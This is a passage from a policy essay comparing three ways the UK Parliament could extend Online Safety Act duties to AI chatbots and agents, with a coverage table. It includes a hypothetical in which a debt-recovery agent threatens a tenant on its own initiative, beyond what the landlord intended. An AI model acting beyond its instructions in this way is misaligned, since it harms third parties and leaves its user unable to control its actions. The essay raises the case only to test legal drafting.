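A legislature can require companies to take proportionate steps against a harm and let them choose which, instead of listing prohibited practices. The Online Safety Act does this in part. Lauro Fava, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, argues that laws that set objectives are "much less prone to being outpaced by technological advancements" than detailed ones. He considers the Act too prescriptive and expects chatbots to need tailored rules, because its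 current rules suit social media and search.

If other regulators are as reluctant as Ofcom to demand anything the law does not mention, a broad duty works best when the law also names a few measures as a minimum. But if that list is too long, companies may treat it as the whole of their duty.

The main drawback is for companies, which can't know in advance whether their steps will be enough. Woods argued against solving this by starting again, telling the Communications and Digital Committee that an entirely new system would discourage services from complying with the present one. It would also mean another long wait for codes and enforcement.

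### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose that Parliament wanted to close the gap that Grok exposed in early 2026 by applying duties on illegal content to chatbots. These simplified drafts use three of the techniques:

- Named category: "The provider of a chatbot must take proportionate measures to prevent it from generating illegal content." A chatbot is software that holds a conversation with a person.
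- Functional definition: "The provider of an internet service that generates content at a user's request must take proportionate measures to prevent it from generating illegal content."
- Delegated power: "The Secretary of State may by regulations apply the illegal content duties to any internet service that can generate content, and impose duties to prevent its use for serious crimes."

The first draft resembles Beeban Kidron's criminal offences but is milder, and the third is a short version of section 216A in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

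An AI agent is software that completes a task in several steps by using other services on a person's behalf. For example, a man might tell an agent to find out where his former partner lives and make her talk to him. While he sleeps, it could search for her address, open three email accounts, send her threats through another company's mail service, and order a tracking device for her car.

| Product | Named category | Functional definition | Delegated power |
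| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone Grok makes an illegal image | Covered | Covered | Covered once ministers act |
| An app undresses a photograph at the press of a button | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered once ministers act |
| An email service suggests the next sentence | Not covered | Covered, though the risk is tiny | Ministers can exempt it |
| The agent sends the threats | Disputed | Covered | Ministers can include it |
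| The agent orders the tracker | Not covered | Not covered | Ministers can include it |

The named category clearly covers the product that caused the scandal, and email providers can tell without legal advice that they are exempt. But the provider of an agent that works overnight on a single instruction can argue that this is not a conversation. Parliament would then have to amend the definition for each new kind of product.

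The functional draft covers the threats because the agent generated them at the man's request. If the drafter had pictured a chatbot and written "content shown to the user", the draft would not cover the threats, since they went to the woman and the man may never have read them. The draft also covers many harmless tools, so it would need exemptions or a minimum size.

The first two drafts do not cover the tracker because an order for a lawful device is not illegal content. The third can cover it only because it also mentions serious crimes, and stalking is a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. That advantage does not come from delegation, because a functional clause could impose the same duty directly if its drafter considered what software might do as well as what it might write.

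All three drafts have trouble covering an agent that goes further than its user intended. If a landlord asks an agent to recover unpaid rent and it threatens the tenant on its own initiative, it may be hard to find anyone who meant to threaten her. Many offences depend on a person's state of mind, so the messages might not count as illegal content. The Parallel Parliament record of the Lords debate includes a demand that regulations remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. Section 216A lets ministers change the relevant definitions, while the other drafts would need an extra sentence.

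The word "provider" is also ambiguous, because one company may have trained the agent's model while another sells the agent and a third runs the mail service. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the AI Act's similar division between providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) stops working in such arrangements, because the original developer cannot foresee the agent's individual steps. The harm is much easier to foresee than the steps, since any company selling such an agent can expect some users to be stalkers. The duty fits best on the company that offers the agent to the public and can stop it, and the model's developer should have to supply information.

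Parliament could also combine the techniques by putting the functional definition in the Act, covering both illegal content and serious crimes, and starting the duty a year later. During that year ministers could exempt low-risk services by regulation, under stated conditions like those in section 218. Their power to do so could expire after five years unless Parliament renewed it.

This combination would change what happens if ministers do nothing. Under section 216A, standalone chatbots stay outside the illegal content duties until a minister acts. Under the combined clause, the duties would begin on the set date, and companies with harmless products would press ministers to exempt them quickly. Small firms might spend money preparing for rules that never applied to them, and the first exemptions would probably be rough. A year's delay would leave time for the consultation the government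 wanted, but the consultation would have to finish within that year.
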